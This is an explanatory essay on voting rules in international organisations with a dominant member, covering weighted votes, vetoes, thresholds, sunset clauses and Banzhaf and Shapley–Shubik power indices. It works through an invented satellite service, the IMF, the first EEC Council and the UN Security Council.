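# Weighted voting, vetoes and sunset clauses in institutions led by dominant states

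## The choices in a voting rule for unequal states

States set up international organisations by treaty to act together, and an organisation's voting rule determines when the agreement of some members counts as a decision of the whole. Under one state, one vote, every member's vote counts equally, whatever its size. Under weighted voting, some members hold more votes than others, usually because they pay more, trade more or have more people. Both arrangements cause problems when one member is a dominant state, with so much more power or resources than the others that the institution would do little without it.

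With equal votes and a simple majority, a group of weak states can commit the strong one to policies that it opposes and will largely pay for. The strong state can foresee this, so it stays away or joins only if the decisions are not binding. *Reconciling power and equality* (2000) warns that a strong state that joins and then loses votes may participate less or use its influence behind the scenes to undo the group's decisions. In 1985 the US Congress applied this sort of pressure openly through the Kassebaum Amendment, which threatened to cut the American contribution to the United Nations unless voting power on the budget reflected what each member paid.

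Votes in proportion to power cause the opposite problem. In a body that decides by simple majority, a state with 55 percent of the votes can decide every question alone, so the other members have little reason to join or obey. Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, find every major system in use unsatisfactory in some way. They attribute this less to great-power selfishness than to the unsolved problem of designing a rule that lets a group decide efficiently while protecting its members' legitimate interests. They suggest quadratic voting, in which the price of votes rises with the square of the number cast, but concede that it may be too unusual for states to adopt soon.

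Many organisations work by consensus and rarely hold a formal vote, but the voting rule still matters in them. Zamora (1980) points out in *Voting in International Economic Organizations* that a single dissenter can force a vote, and that members tolerate consensus because the formal rule protects their vital interests if agreement breaks down.

### The terms, with an invented example

Suppose five states run a satellite-tracking service. Arden, the dominant state, pays 40 percent of the cost. Brill pays 20 percent, Corran and Dace 15 each, and Elm 10. Each state holds one vote for every percent it pays.

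A member's voting weight is its share of all the votes, so Arden's is 40 percent. Every member receives the same number of basic votes, whatever it pays. If the five members split 20 of 100 votes equally and the other 80 in proportion to payment, Arden would fall to 36 percent and Elm would rise to 12 percent.

The threshold is the share of votes a proposal needs to pass. At a threshold of 65 percent, a proposal with 60 percent of the votes fails. Any threshold above one half, such as 65 or 85 percent, is a supermajority.

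A veto is one member's power to stop a decision alone. The treaty may grant it explicitly ("no launch without Arden's consent"), or it may result from how the votes are divided. At a 65 percent threshold, nothing passes if Arden objects, because the other four states have only 60 votes between them. A blocking minority is a group of members with enough votes to stop a decision. At 65 percent, Corran, Dace and Elm can block a decision that only Arden and Brill support. A double majority rule requires a decision to pass two separate counts. If the service required more than half of the votes and also the support of three of the five states, Arden and Brill could not decide by themselves, even with 60 votes.

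A sunset clause ends a rule or privilege on a set date or after a specified event unless the members renew it. For example, Arden's written veto lapses after ten years unless four of the five states vote to keep it. A review clause only obliges the members to discuss a rule again at a set time. Under such a clause, the five states meet in the tenth year to discuss Arden's 40 votes, and Arden keeps them if the states don't agree on a change.

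### Power to act and power to block

Power to act is the ability to get a decision passed, and a member has more of it when it needs fewer partners. Power to block is the ability to stop the others from passing one. A change of rule can raise one of these powers and lower the other, although people often speak of a state's "influence" in an organisation as a single quantity. The table shows both powers for Arden under six rules, with payments unchanged.

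| Rule | Partners Arden needs to pass a decision | Can the others decide without Arden? | States with a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each, more than half | Any two | Yes, any three of them | None |
| Weighted votes, more than half | Brill, Corran or Dace | Only if all four agree | None |
| Weighted votes, more than half, plus three of the five states | Any two | Only if all four agree | None |
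| Weighted votes, at least 65 percent | Any two | No | Arden |
| Weighted votes, at least 85 percent | Brill and any two of the rest | No | Arden and Brill |
| Unanimity | All four | No | All five |

Raising the threshold from more than half to 65 percent both constrains Arden and protects it. Under the lower threshold, Arden can run the service with one partner, but the four smaller states can overrule it if they all unite. At 65 percent, Arden needs two partners, but the smaller states can no longer overrule it even when all four agree. This combination largely explains why both sides can find a supermajority acceptable.

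Arden also has a reason not to push the threshold too high, because Brill gains a veto above 80 percent. To be the only state with a veto under these weights, Arden needs a threshold above 60 percent and no higher than 80.

Under the count of states in the third row, Arden needs two partners, as it does under the 65 percent threshold, but it has no veto. A voting rule can therefore constrain a leading state without giving it a veto, if that state is willing to sign the agreement.

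All of this assumes that each state decides its vote independently. If Elm depends on Arden and always votes with it, Arden needs to win over only one independent state to reach the 65 percent threshold. The number of calculations also grows quickly with the number of members, so analysts use voting power formulas for larger bodies.

### From unanimity to the unequal rules of 1944 and 1945

Most early international bodies gave every member a veto. Governments held that nobody could impose a decision on a sovereign state against its will, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a research note that draws on Zamora's history. *Weighting of Votes in an International Assembly* names equality of representation and unanimity as the two principles of past organisations. Equality was also a practical matter at the Paris telegraph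 conference of 1865, where the Swiss delegate Kern observed that some states had sent two delegates to a committee and others only one. The conference record, published by the International Telecommunication Union, puts the exchange under the heading "One vote per country".

There were early exceptions. Zamora says the Central Commission for the Navigation of the Rhine, which he dates to 1804, was apparently the first international organisation to weight votes, which it did when choosing its chief inspector. The idea also appeared in political theory. *Weighted Voting in International Organizations* cites Sir George Cornewall Lewis, who wrote in 1849 of cases in which opinions had been "weighed instead of counted".

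States first relaxed the unanimity rule in the technical unions of the later nineteenth century, which dealt with matters such as post and telegraphs. Forethought says they did so because unanimity was impractical for routine business, the unions had narrow powers, and the experts who staffed them minded losing a vote less than diplomats did. In the 1878 convention of the Universal Postal Union, states gave up their veto where being outvoted would do them little harm. Each country had one vote, but the threshold for changes proposed between the union's congresses depended on the subject. Changing the articles on postage rates, transit charges and the keeping of revenue required unanimity, changing most other articles required two thirds, and settling a question of interpretation required a simple majority.

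Other bodies tied votes to money. According to Zamora, members of the International Institute of Agriculture chose their voting power by choosing which class of contribution to pay. After the First World War, organisations that managed trade in a single commodity also adopted weighted voting. Members' exports and imports of the commodity were an obvious basis for allocating votes.

The League of Nations, founded in 1919 to keep the peace, went back to unanimity for its main business. Lord Robert Cecil, the British delegate at the drafting, held that international decisions "must by the nature of things be unanimous". But the *Covenant of the League of Nations* (1919), in UN Geneva's text, made exceptions. A majority could decide procedural matters, and two thirds of the Assembly, where all members sat, could admit a new member. When the smaller Council reported on a dispute, the votes of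 the parties did not count towards unanimity. If the dispute went to the Assembly, its report had the same force as a unanimous Council report if it won what was in effect a double majority, made up of all the states on the Council and a majority of the other members, again excluding the parties. According to Zamora, the League in practice increasingly made decisions by procedures that allowed majority rule.

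The great powers had guaranteed seats on the League Council but no special power to block decisions, because every Council member could do so. In 1945 the founders of the United Nations dropped unanimity for the new Security Council and kept a veto only for its five permanent members. They gave every state one vote in the General Assembly. The founders of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank had chosen weighted votes in 1944. They set the weights by a formula for economic strength, whereas some earlier bodies had let members choose their weights.

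No single voting rule has become standard since then. Blake and Payton (2015), in *Balancing design objectives*, classified the founding rules of 266 organisations created between 1944 and 2005. About 45 percent decided by majority with equal votes, 35 percent by unanimity and 20 percent by weighted votes. New organisations have chosen weighting less often since the late 1970s.

### The decisions a designer has to make

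The drafters of a voting rule for unequal states have to settle seven points, and a gap in one can undermine a careful decision on another.

1. Who votes. Membership can shift power more quietly than weights do. The Universal Postal Union gave each country one vote, but its convention counted the French colonies together as a country, and likewise the Danish, Spanish, Dutch and Portuguese colonies, British India and Canada. France thus had a second vote under a rule of strict equality. The drafter also has to decide whether a state may vote on its own case and whether an absent member can block. The League required the agreement only of members represented at the meeting, so a state had to turn up to use its veto.

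2. With what weight. Payments, trade and population are the usual measures, and some weights are simply the outcome of a bargain. Basic votes soften any of them, but it matters how the treaty states them. If the invented service fixed its basic votes at 20 in total and the votes for payment later grew from 80 to 160, the basic share would fall from 20 percent to 11. The Asian Development Bank avoids this, Zamora notes, by stating basic votes as a percentage of the total. The African Development Fund went further and gave half of all votes to the African side and half to the developed countries, although the latter supplied most of the money. Zamora thinks they accepted this partly because the fund was a minor matter for them.

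3. At what threshold. A higher threshold makes decisions slower and costlier to reach, but it lowers the risk that a majority exploits the states it outvotes. There is also the question of obedience. Maggi and Morelli (2003), in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, modelled a group of sovereign states that nobody can force to comply, and unanimity came out as the best rule over a wide range of conditions. The intuition is that a state which could have stopped a decision and did not has little reason to break it later. For a dominant state the point has particular force, as it is usually the member whom the others are least able to punish.

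4. On which matters. A single threshold for everything is rare. The strictest rules, by Forethought's survey, tend to cover money, security and amendments to the treaty. Once thresholds differ, members will fight over which category a question belongs to. Under the League Covenant the appointment of a committee to investigate a matter counted as procedure, so a majority could open an inquiry over the objection of any one state.

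5. Who may block alone. The five permanent members of the Security Council have a veto because the UN Charter grants it to them. The United States has one at the IMF because its votes exceed what the others can spare under the highest threshold. A veto in words survives the decline of the state that holds it. One that rests on arithmetic does not: if Arden's weight fell to 30 percent, the other four would hold 70 votes and could pass decisions at 65 percent without it.

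6. For how long. The 1878 postal convention had no end date, though any country could leave on a year's notice. The Covenant made the League's plans for reducing armaments subject to reconsideration at least every ten years, which is a review clause. A sunset clause goes further, and then a great deal turns on the default at expiry, the rule that applies if the parties agree on nothing. If Arden's veto lapses and the service returns to a simple majority, Arden has a reason to negotiate before the date. If the old rule continues until everyone agrees on a new one, Arden can keep its veto by refusing every proposal.

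7. Who may change the rule. The postal convention protected postage rates by unanimity, but the article that laid down this protection was not on the list of articles it protected. On a plain reading, two thirds of the members could have removed it. The more common problem for unequal states is the reverse. If amending the treaty of the satellite service takes 65 percent, Arden can veto any attempt to take its veto away, and a promise to revisit the matter later gives the others nothing that they can enforce. With a sunset clause and a simple majority as the default, the veto ends without a vote, and Arden has to win the others' support to prolong it.

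## Why strong states accept binding votes and weak states accept unequal ones

A voting rule lasts only while the states it governs would rather live under it than leave. A state's outside option is what it can achieve by acting alone or through another institution. A state has reason to join if it expects to gain more from membership than from that option, after subtracting its payments and the harm from votes it will lose. Since no one can force a sovereign state to stay in an organisation, membership has to remain the better choice even as the members' relative power changes.

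### What the strong state gets for accepting limits

Ikenberry (2000), in *After Victory*, examines the settlements that followed major wars, chiefly those of 1815, 1919 and 1945. A state that wins such a war holds a sudden surplus of power. It can dominate the other states, abandon them to their disputes, or try to turn its temporary advantage into a lasting order. The weaker states fear both domination and abandonment. The leader therefore accepts institutions that limit how it uses its power, and gives up some immediate gains. In return, the weaker states commit themselves to an order that favours the leader. Lipscy, in *Renegotiating the World Order*, counts Ikenberry among the scholars who think that institutions can prolong such an order past the peak of the dominant state's power.

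The satellite service from the previous section can show why both sides might agree. Suppose that without agreed rules the five states quarrel over every decision, which cuts the yearly value of their cooperation from 100 units to 85. For ten years Arden is strong enough to take 65 of the 85. Then its lead shrinks and it gets only 40.

| | Years 1–10, per year | Years 11–20, per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
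| No agreed rules: Arden | 65 | 40 | 1,050 |
| No agreed rules: the other four | 20 | 45 | 650 |
| Agreed rules: Arden | 58 | 58 | 1,160 |
| Agreed rules: the other four | 42 | 42 | 840 |

Both sides do better with the rules over twenty years, but Arden could gain by breaking them in the first decade, and the others could gain by doing so in the second. Ikenberry asks why weak states that expect the leader to decline don't wait for a better deal. In this example, they would lose 22 units a year for ten years by waiting.

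Ikenberry argues that institutions can hold states to a bargain they would rather leave, partly because they become hard to abandon once states have built routines and further agreements around them. He also argues that democracies can bind themselves more credibly, because other governments can follow their debates and press their own case. In 1815 a proposed general security guarantee failed, mainly because the states involved could not make binding commitments. The 1945 settlement among the industrial democracies went furthest in binding its members.

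The cases are few, and after 1945 the Soviet threat gave America's allies a separate reason to cooperate. Ikenberry recognises this difficulty, so he emphasises that the Western institutions outlasted the Cold War. Their survival did not settle whether the United States would stay bound by them. Ikenberry (2019), looking back at the book, described the first Trump administration's policy as a "radical assault" on the order the United States had built.

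A strong state also gets more immediate benefits. Other members share the cost, and an organisation can often act where the state's own government cannot. Stone (2008) points out in *The Scope of IMF Conditionality* that in an emergency the IMF can raise more money than the American aid agency, and do so faster, without a vote in Congress.

Legitimacy is another reason strong states accept binding votes. Thompson's *Coercion Through IOs* proposes that powerful states send coercive policies through international organisations because approval by a body with varied and representative members informs foreign leaders and their publics about the strong state's intentions and the likely consequences of its policy. That information affects how much support the state receives. An institution that always agreed with the leading state could not provide it, so that state has a selfish reason to leave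 the institution some independence.

Equal votes can leave a strong state with too little influence. UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, gives each country one vote. In the early 1980s the United States paid the largest share of the budget but often lost votes. Lipscy recounts that the United States asked for decisions to require the support of the major contributors, failed to get this, and withdrew in 1984, as it had threatened. It stayed out for nearly twenty years, but serious reform began only in 1999.

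### What weak states get for accepting fewer votes

A weak state's alternative to an unequal vote is often no vote. If Arden runs its own tracking service, it need not consult Elm. Inside the joint service, Elm's 10 votes can help form a blocking minority, and Elm knows in advance from a written rule which decisions can bind it. Ikenberry describes well-institutionalised orders as ones that "limit the returns to power". In such an order, a state that loses one decision knows that the winner cannot use the victory to take everything else.

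Weak states also tend to have worse alternatives. Stone writes in *Controlling Institutions* that only the United States has attractive options for acting alone in many fields, while most other governments can reach most of their foreign policy aims only through international organisations. Even a small formal share in an organisation can therefore matter a good deal to them.

Lloyd Gruber's *Ruling the World* (2000) gives a less comfortable explanation of why weak states sign. Gruber argues that some states have "go-it-alone power", meaning they can set up an institution without the others and, by doing so, remove the status quo as an option. Suppose Elm gets 10 units a year from the present patchwork of national trackers. It would get 7 from joining a new service on Arden's terms and 3 from staying out while the others went ahead. Elm would stop the service if it could. But if Arden and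 Brill can launch without it, Elm can no longer get 10, so it joins to get 7 rather than 3.

Gruber applies this argument to the European Monetary System and to Mexico's entry into the North American Free Trade Agreement, which came after Canada had already made its own trade deal with the United States. On this account, Mexico's leaders could prefer membership to exclusion and still have preferred the situation before either deal. A state that signs expects to do better inside the institution than outside it, but may still be worse off than if the institution had never existed.

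A state that joined only because exclusion was worse has little attachment to the rules and will reconsider its membership as soon as it has a tolerable alternative. A drafter who relies on fear of exclusion therefore has to consider how long exclusion will remain worse than membership.

### Bargaining when one member can act alone

Outside options also affect votes after members have joined. Erik Voeten's *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action* (2001) models bargaining in the UN Security Council when one superpower can use force without the Council's approval, alone or with allies, even if other permanent members veto a resolution.

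In a simplified example, the forcefulness of an intervention runs from 0, which means doing nothing, to 100. The superpower wants 100 and a reluctant permanent member wants 20. Each state's loss is the distance between the outcome and what it wants. If the superpower cannot act alone, the reluctant member will accept a resolution up to 40, because 40 is as far from 20 as doing nothing is. In a second case, the superpower can carry out its preferred intervention alone, but doing so takes more money and loses it support.

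| Extra cost of acting alone | What follows a veto | Resolutions that leave neither side worse off than a veto |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | Nothing happens | 0 to 40 |
| 70 | The superpower acts alone at 100 | 30 to 100 |
| 30 | The superpower acts alone at 100 | 70 to 100 |

At a cost of 110, the superpower would rather do nothing than act alone, so the veto fully protects the reluctant member. At a cost of 30, the superpower rejects any resolution below 70, and the reluctant member still prefers a resolution at 70 to the full intervention the superpower would otherwise carry out alone. The reluctant member's veto is the same in all three rows, but the outcome moves from at most 40 to at least 70.

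The veto keeps some value even in the last row, because the superpower saves 30 by getting approval and may make concessions to get it. Other states can raise that saving by refusing to support unauthorised action. Misjudgement is a danger on both sides. If the reluctant member believes the saving is 110 when it is 30, it will hold out for 40 and get 100.

Something similar happened in trade, under rules that gave no state extra votes. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and its 1995 successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO), have taken decisions by consensus, so any member can formally object. Richard Steinberg's *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002) compares law-based and power-based bargaining under this rule. Law-based bargaining produces roughly symmetrical results that leave no member worse off. In power-based bargaining, governments use power from outside the rules,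 such as the value of access to their markets, which invisibly weights the votes. The results are lopsided and may leave some members worse off. Steinberg finds that governments launched trade rounds through law-based bargaining but used power-based bargaining to close them, which is when they made the binding law.

At the end of the Uruguay Round, the negotiation that created the WTO, the United States and the European Community joined the new organisation and withdrew from the old GATT. A country that rejected the new package could stay in the old agreement, but that agreement no longer guaranteed it access to the two largest markets. The United States and the European Community thus used go-it-alone power even though the rules treated all members as formally equal. Steinberg thinks the powerful states kept the consensus rule partly because they learn from it what others will accept, which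 helps them draft proposals.

Consensus has not always worked so well for strong states. According to Stone's *Controlling Institutions*, developing countries led by Brazil, India and China resisted the rich countries' agenda in the following round, while the rich countries blocked progress on agriculture. Consensus let the weaker side refuse a deal, so states with good alternatives turned to bilateral and regional treaties.

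### Informal control in urgent cases

Stone's theory in *Controlling Institutions* explains why a leader can have much more influence than its votes suggest without the other members leaving. An organisation has formal rules, which govern ordinary business and reflect broad agreement, and unwritten ones, which let the leading state take temporary control when a matter is urgent for it. Stone argues that a state with a good outside option cannot credibly promise to obey a rule that hurts it badly when the stakes are high. The other leading states tolerate the exceptions because they keep the strongest member committed to the institution. Weak states stay only if they benefit enough from ordinary business. If the leader intervenes too often, it destroys the legitimacy that made the organisation useful to it.

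The United States held about 17 percent of the IMF's votes in the period Stone (2008) studied, far short of a majority, and its influence came through other channels. The Executive Board almost always decided unanimously and could not amend loan proposals, so the important choices came earlier, when the Fund's management negotiated with the borrower. Most directors never saw the confidential briefs for those negotiations, but the American director routinely interviewed the heads of IMF missions to Latin America before and after their trips. In some large crises, senior US Treasury officials were involved in the details.

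To test the theory, Stone used IMF records on 96 countries that had IMF programmes between 1992 and 2002. The records sort loan conditions into 19 categories, from budget deficits to privatisation, and Stone counted how many applied at each review. The average in a typical month was six. Stone used one statistical model to estimate how willing each country was to seek a programme and how willing the IMF was to grant one, and a second to estimate what made the conditions broader or narrower. Stone mainly used American foreign aid to measure a country's importance to the United States.

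Countries that received American aid were 39 percent more likely to have a programme approved. Aid from other rich countries had no discernible effect. American aid was also associated with narrower conditions, but only for vulnerable borrowers, meaning those with heavy debt payments, much short-term debt and an economy dependent on trade. For a highly vulnerable borrower with a capable administration, a one-standard-deviation increase in American aid was associated with conditions about a third narrower. Among countries without American aid, vulnerability made no difference to the conditions.

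This on-and-off pattern is the best evidence for the theory. If the United States simply ran the Fund, its favourites should have received easy terms all the time. If the result reflected a hidden feature of aid recipients, it is hard to see why the effect should appear mainly when they were in trouble. Still, the data show only when American influence worked, and other members' consent to it has to be inferred from their staying in the Fund. The finding also depends heavily on aid as a measure of a country's importance to the United States, since similarity in UN voting had no clear effect. In the book, Stone extends the tests to the size of loans and the enforcement of conditions, and uses archives and interviews to follow five crises, from Mexico in 1994 to Argentina in 2001.

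Stone (2008) expected American intervention to loosen conditions, because it was meant as a favour to a client state. But Park and Stone later found, in *Lobbying for Conditionality*, that IMF programmes contained more conditions of several kinds when American financial firms lobbied narrowly on banking issues. Informal access to the dominant state can therefore hurt a borrower as well as help it.

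Stone's bargain also depends on broad agreement about the organisation's purpose. The IMF's main shareholders wanted similar economic policies most of the time and disagreed mainly about exceptions. Stone argues that where states expect a deep and lasting conflict, the weaker ones will hesitate to delegate authority that a stronger rival could capture. This suggests that informal exceptions would work less well among rivals, who have less reason to assume that the leader will use its access sparingly.

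### How quickly votes follow power

Ikenberry's bargain depends on rules lasting when power shifts. In *Renegotiating the World Order*, Lipscy examines when they do by comparing international institutions with firms in a market. Members that can easily get the same service elsewhere can threaten to leave, and the institution has to adjust. If an institution has no good substitute, dissatisfied members have little leverage and the original distribution of votes can survive for decades.

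The IMF and the World Bank began together in 1944 and share much of their membership and design. *Explaining Institutional Change*, Lipscy's earlier article, compares them to isolate the effect of competition. A government that dislikes the World Bank can give development aid directly or through another bank. The IMF's crisis lending is harder to replace, because it requires worldwide surveillance, a lot of money at short notice and an outsider to take the blame for unpopular conditions.

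In the early 1980s Japan, by then the world's second-largest economy, campaigned in the World Bank and the IMF for more votes, more Japanese staff and more respect for its ideas about development, and threatened to withhold money from both. Lipscy reports that Japan reached its goals much faster in the World Bank. The comparison is informative because Japan had the same national power in both campaigns and made similar demands, although one country's experience cannot rule out every other explanation. IMF voting shares were also slow to adjust more broadly. More than half a century after the Second World War, Germany, Italy and Japan still had smaller voting shares relative to their shares of the world economy than the wartime Allies in the G7 did.

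Weak competition from other institutions protects a leader's early privileges, which makes membership more attractive to a leader that expects to decline. It also gives rising members a reason to build a competing institution. States also care about rank for its own sake. Brazil left the League of Nations in 1926 after failing to get a permanent Council seat. It had turned down a semi-permanent seat, which would have let it stay on the Council for as long as the Assembly kept electing it.

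### Whether votes merely record power

Realists, who explain international politics mainly by the distribution of power, think this discussion gives voting rules too much credit. In Ikenberry's summary, Robert Gilpin argues that an international order reflects the distribution of power at the time, and that a new leader rewrites the terms when that distribution changes. Schweller, in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praises much of Ikenberry's book but doubts its central idea that institutions can bind states. On this view, strong states obey a vote when it suits them, and the allocation of votes only reflects which states were strong when it was set.

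Lipscy's comparison suggests that votes do not simply follow power after a delay, as is usually argued. If they did, they would adjust at about the same pace in every institution where the same states meet. The IMF reform agreed in 2010 did not come into force until 2016 because the United States could hold it up while Congress delayed. A realist can answer that a state's alternatives to an institution are themselves a kind of power. Lipscy's evidence then counts against a crude realism that considers only armies and national income, but not against a version that includes those alternatives.

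A lag also proves little unless the votes affect decisions. Stone's IMF data partly support the realists, since a borrower's quota, which sets most of its votes, had no discernible effect on the breadth of its loan conditions. Stone (2013) adds that models which treat the legal text as a full description of the game explain little. But the same data contradict the idea that the strongest state decides everything, because in most cases the Fund adjusted its conditions to local circumstances without any sign of American interference.

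Better evidence would come from cases in which a strong state lost a vote on something it cared about and complied despite real harm to its interests, or in which a voting rule changed while power stayed the same and the decisions changed with it. Such cases are rarer, partly because governments avoid calling votes they expect to lose. The available evidence suggests that formal votes matter most in ordinary business and in setting what happens when nobody intervenes. They constrain a leading state least when the stakes are high and it can act outside the institution.

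### A checklist for the bargain

A drafter can check a proposed rule against the following points before working out anybody's voting power.

The strong state needs:

- More from membership than it could get alone, including on the few questions it cares about most. If it would still act alone on one of these, the drafter should narrow the institution's powers there or give the state some protection against being outvoted.
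- Something it cannot produce by itself, such as other members' money or approval that outsiders will believe.
- Some assurance that the others will keep to the rules after its lead shrinks. Without it, the state has a reason to take what it can now.

The weaker states need:

- More from membership than from exclusion, and preferably more than they had before the institution existed. Otherwise they will look for a way out as soon as one appears.
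- Enough votes to stop a harmful decision if they combine, together with access to the proposals and information on which the real bargaining depends.
- A limit on exceptions for the leader. If urgent cases call for special treatment, the rule should define them and make each use visible to the other members.
- A way for votes to change as power changes that does not depend on the leader's consent.

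## Calculating who can decide and who can block

Members judge a voting rule partly by what it lets them block or pass. Both depend on the voting weights and the threshold, but a member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to either. A member has a veto if all the other members' votes together are below the threshold. Influence short of a veto is harder to measure because it depends on how many combinations of members could pass a decision.

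### The test for a veto

Let w be a member's share of the votes and q the threshold, both as fractions of all the votes, and suppose a proposal passes if it gets at least q. When the member votes no, the others can raise at most 1 − w. They fail if 1 − w is less than q, so the member can block alone when

w > 1 − q

If a decision requires at least 65 percent of the vote, any member with more than 35 percent has a veto. Arden, the dominant state in the invented satellite service, has 40 percent, so it can block a decision alone. A group of members can also block a decision if their combined share is more than 35 percent. If the treaty instead requires "more than" 65 percent, a share of exactly 35 percent is also enough to block.

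The dilution margin is how far the votes of other members can grow before a member loses its veto. Suppose the member's own votes stay fixed while the others gain votes, so that the total grows by a fraction g. The member's share falls from w to w / (1 + g). The veto ends when that share reaches 1 − q, which gives

g = w / (1 − q) − 1

Arden's margin is 0.40 / 0.35 − 1, or about 14 percent. The other four states' combined votes can grow from 60 to just over 74 before Arden loses its veto. The margin is a fraction of all current votes. Dividing it by 1 − w gives the growth as a fraction of the other states' own votes, which is 24 percent here. If the margin is zero or less, the member has no veto.

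The IMF requires 85 percent of votes for its most important decisions, so a member needs more than 15 percent to block one on its own. In the list used in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2026), the United States holds 831,394 votes, or 16.49 percent of the total. Its dilution margin is therefore about 9.9 percent, which means other members could gain roughly 500,000 votes in total before the American veto ended. China has 306,281 votes, so it could more than double its total without ending the veto if no other member gained votes. In 1999 the American share was 17.55 percent and the margin was 17 percent.

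### Counting coalitions

A weighted voting game consists of a threshold and a list of members' weights. With a 65 percent threshold, the satellite service is the game [65; 40, 20, 15, 15, 10]. A coalition is any set of members that might vote yes, and it wins if its weights total at least the threshold. With n members there are 2ⁿ coalitions, including the empty one and the one with every member, so the service's five members can form 32. A member of a winning coalition is critical if the coalition would lose without that member.

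Arden needs any two partners at this threshold. The winning coalitions are therefore Arden with two, three or four of the others, which makes 6 + 4 + 1 = 11. Arden is critical in all of them. Brill is critical only in the three coalitions that contain Arden, Brill and exactly one other state. Corran, Dace and Elm are also critical in three coalitions each, although Elm has half of Brill's votes.

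All the usual measures of voting power start from such counts.

| Measure | Calculation | Arden | Each other state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Banzhaf index | Coalitions in which the member is critical, divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹ | 11/16 = 68.8% | 3/16 = 18.8% |
| Banzhaf share | The member's critical count, divided by the sum of all members' counts | 11/23 = 47.8% | 3/23 = 13.0% |
| Shapley–Shubik index | Orders of joining in which the member is pivotal, divided by all orders | 60% | 10% |
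| Power to prevent action | The member's critical count, divided by the number of winning coalitions | 11/11 = 100% | 3/11 = 27.3% |
| Power to initiate action | The member's critical count, divided by the number of losing coalitions | 11/21 = 52.4% | 3/21 = 14.3% |

The absolute Banzhaf index is the probability that a member's vote would decide the outcome if every other member voted by tossing a coin. The Banzhaf share rescales the members' indices so that they add up to 100 percent.

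A member's Shapley–Shubik index is the probability that its arrival makes a coalition win when members join one at a time in random order. The member whose arrival does this is called pivotal. Arden is pivotal if it arrives third, fourth or fifth out of five, so its index is 3/5. In an institution with n members, each winning coalition in which a member is critical alongside s others adds s!(n − s − 1)!/n! to that member's index.

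The last two measures come from the sociologist James Coleman, who also defined the power of a body to act as the number of winning coalitions divided by 2ⁿ, the number of possible coalitions among n members. For the satellite service this is 11/32, or about 34 percent. Under unanimity it would be 1/32.

*Voting Power Measurement* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2004) traces how researchers kept reinventing ideas about voting power. Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to the American Constitutional Convention of 1787, saw that a state's voting power need not be proportional to its votes. In 1946 Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist, published what amounts to the absolute Banzhaf index while thinking about the new United Nations. He used it to argue for voting weights based on the square root of population. The American lawyer John Banzhaf arrived at a similar measure in 1965 without knowing of Penrose's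 work.

Felsenthal and Machover also separate two meanings of voting power that these researchers often confused. One is influence over whether a decision passes, which the Banzhaf index measures. The other is a member's expected share of a prize that the winners divide among themselves, which is how Shapley and Shubik framed their index. Influence is the more useful meaning for most international organisations, because a decision to inspect a laboratory or lend to a government usually affects members however they voted.

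The choice of index can greatly affect a member's measured power. Petróczy gives the example of a body with a 50 percent threshold, where one member has 20 percent of the votes and many small members split the rest equally. With 100 small members, the large one has a Banzhaf share of 74 percent and a Shapley–Shubik index of 25 percent. With 300, its Banzhaf share is almost 100 percent, while its Shapley–Shubik index has barely changed. The Banzhaf index treats each vote as an independent coin toss, so hundreds of small members split almost evenly and the large member almost always decides.

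### Luxembourg in the first EEC Council

The European Economic Community (EEC), a forerunner of the European Union, began in 1958 with six members. In its Council, France, Germany and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had 2, and Luxembourg had 1. A decision needed 12 of the 17 votes.

Luxembourg had almost 6 percent of the votes but no influence under this rule. Every other member had an even number of votes, so any coalition without Luxembourg had an even total. A coalition with 12 or more votes had already won. Any other coalition had at most 10, and Luxembourg's single vote could raise that only to 11, one short of the 12 needed.

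The full count takes a few lines. Leaving Luxembourg out, there are seven winning coalitions:

- The three large states alone win with exactly 12 votes, and all three are critical.
- The three large states with either Belgium or the Netherlands make two coalitions of 14 votes. Each large state is critical, but the smaller one is not.
- All five have 16 votes, and nobody is critical.
- Any two large states with both Belgium and the Netherlands make three coalitions of 12 votes, in which everyone is critical.

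Each large state is thus critical five times, and Belgium and the Netherlands three times each. Adding Luxembourg to any of the seven winning coalitions doesn't change who is critical, so counting the coalitions with and without it doubles these counts to 10 and 6. Luxembourg is never critical. The Banzhaf shares are therefore 23.8 percent for each large state, 14.3 percent each for Belgium and the Netherlands, and zero for Luxembourg. The corresponding Shapley–Shubik shares are similar, at 23.3 percent, 15 percent and zero. Of the 64 possible coalitions, 14 can pass a decision, so the body's power to act is 22 percent.

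If the threshold had been one vote higher, at 13, Luxembourg would have been critical in four coalitions, the same number as Belgium, which had twice as many votes. The treaty did give Luxembourg some influence, because some decisions also needed the support of four states and Luxembourg could be the fourth.

Changing weights can produce equally odd results. Petróczy cites Dreyer and Schotter's work on an amendment to the IMF's founding treaty that would reduce 38 countries' voting weight but increase their power on the Banzhaf index. A drafter who changes a weight or a threshold therefore has to recalculate every member's power, including that of members whose votes stay the same.

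### The Security Council as a weighted game

The UN Security Council has five permanent and ten elected members. If nobody abstains, a decision on a substantive matter needs nine yes votes, including those of all five permanent members. *A Toric Approach to Social Choice Theory* (Turna and Wormleighton, 2026) expresses this as a weighted game in which each permanent member has weight 7, each elected member has weight 1 and the threshold is 39.

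The total weight is 45, and a decision needs 39. If one permanent member votes no, the other members have at most 38, so the decision fails. The five permanent members together have 35 and need four elected members to reach 39. Seven elected members can also block a decision, because the remaining members have only 38.

Voting power has to be calculated from coalitions, because different weights can produce the same decisions. Raising each permanent member's weight from 7 to 100 and setting the threshold at 504 would change no outcome, so a weight of 7 does not mean that a permanent member is seven times as powerful as an elected one. A winning coalition needs all five permanent members and at least four of the ten elected ones. There are 848 such coalitions, and each permanent member is critical in all of them. An elected member is critical only when exactly three other elected members have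 joined, which happens in 84.

| Measure | Each permanent member | Each elected member |
|---|---|---|
| Coalitions in which it is critical | 848 | 84 |
| Banzhaf share | 16.7% | 1.7% |
| Shapley–Shubik index | 19.6% | 0.19% |
| Power to prevent action | 100% | 9.9% |

A permanent member of the UN Security Council is about ten times as powerful as an elected member on the Banzhaf index and about a hundred times as powerful on the Shapley–Shubik index. The same members have a veto under both indices, but neither index is a uniquely correct measure of how much power the veto gives them.

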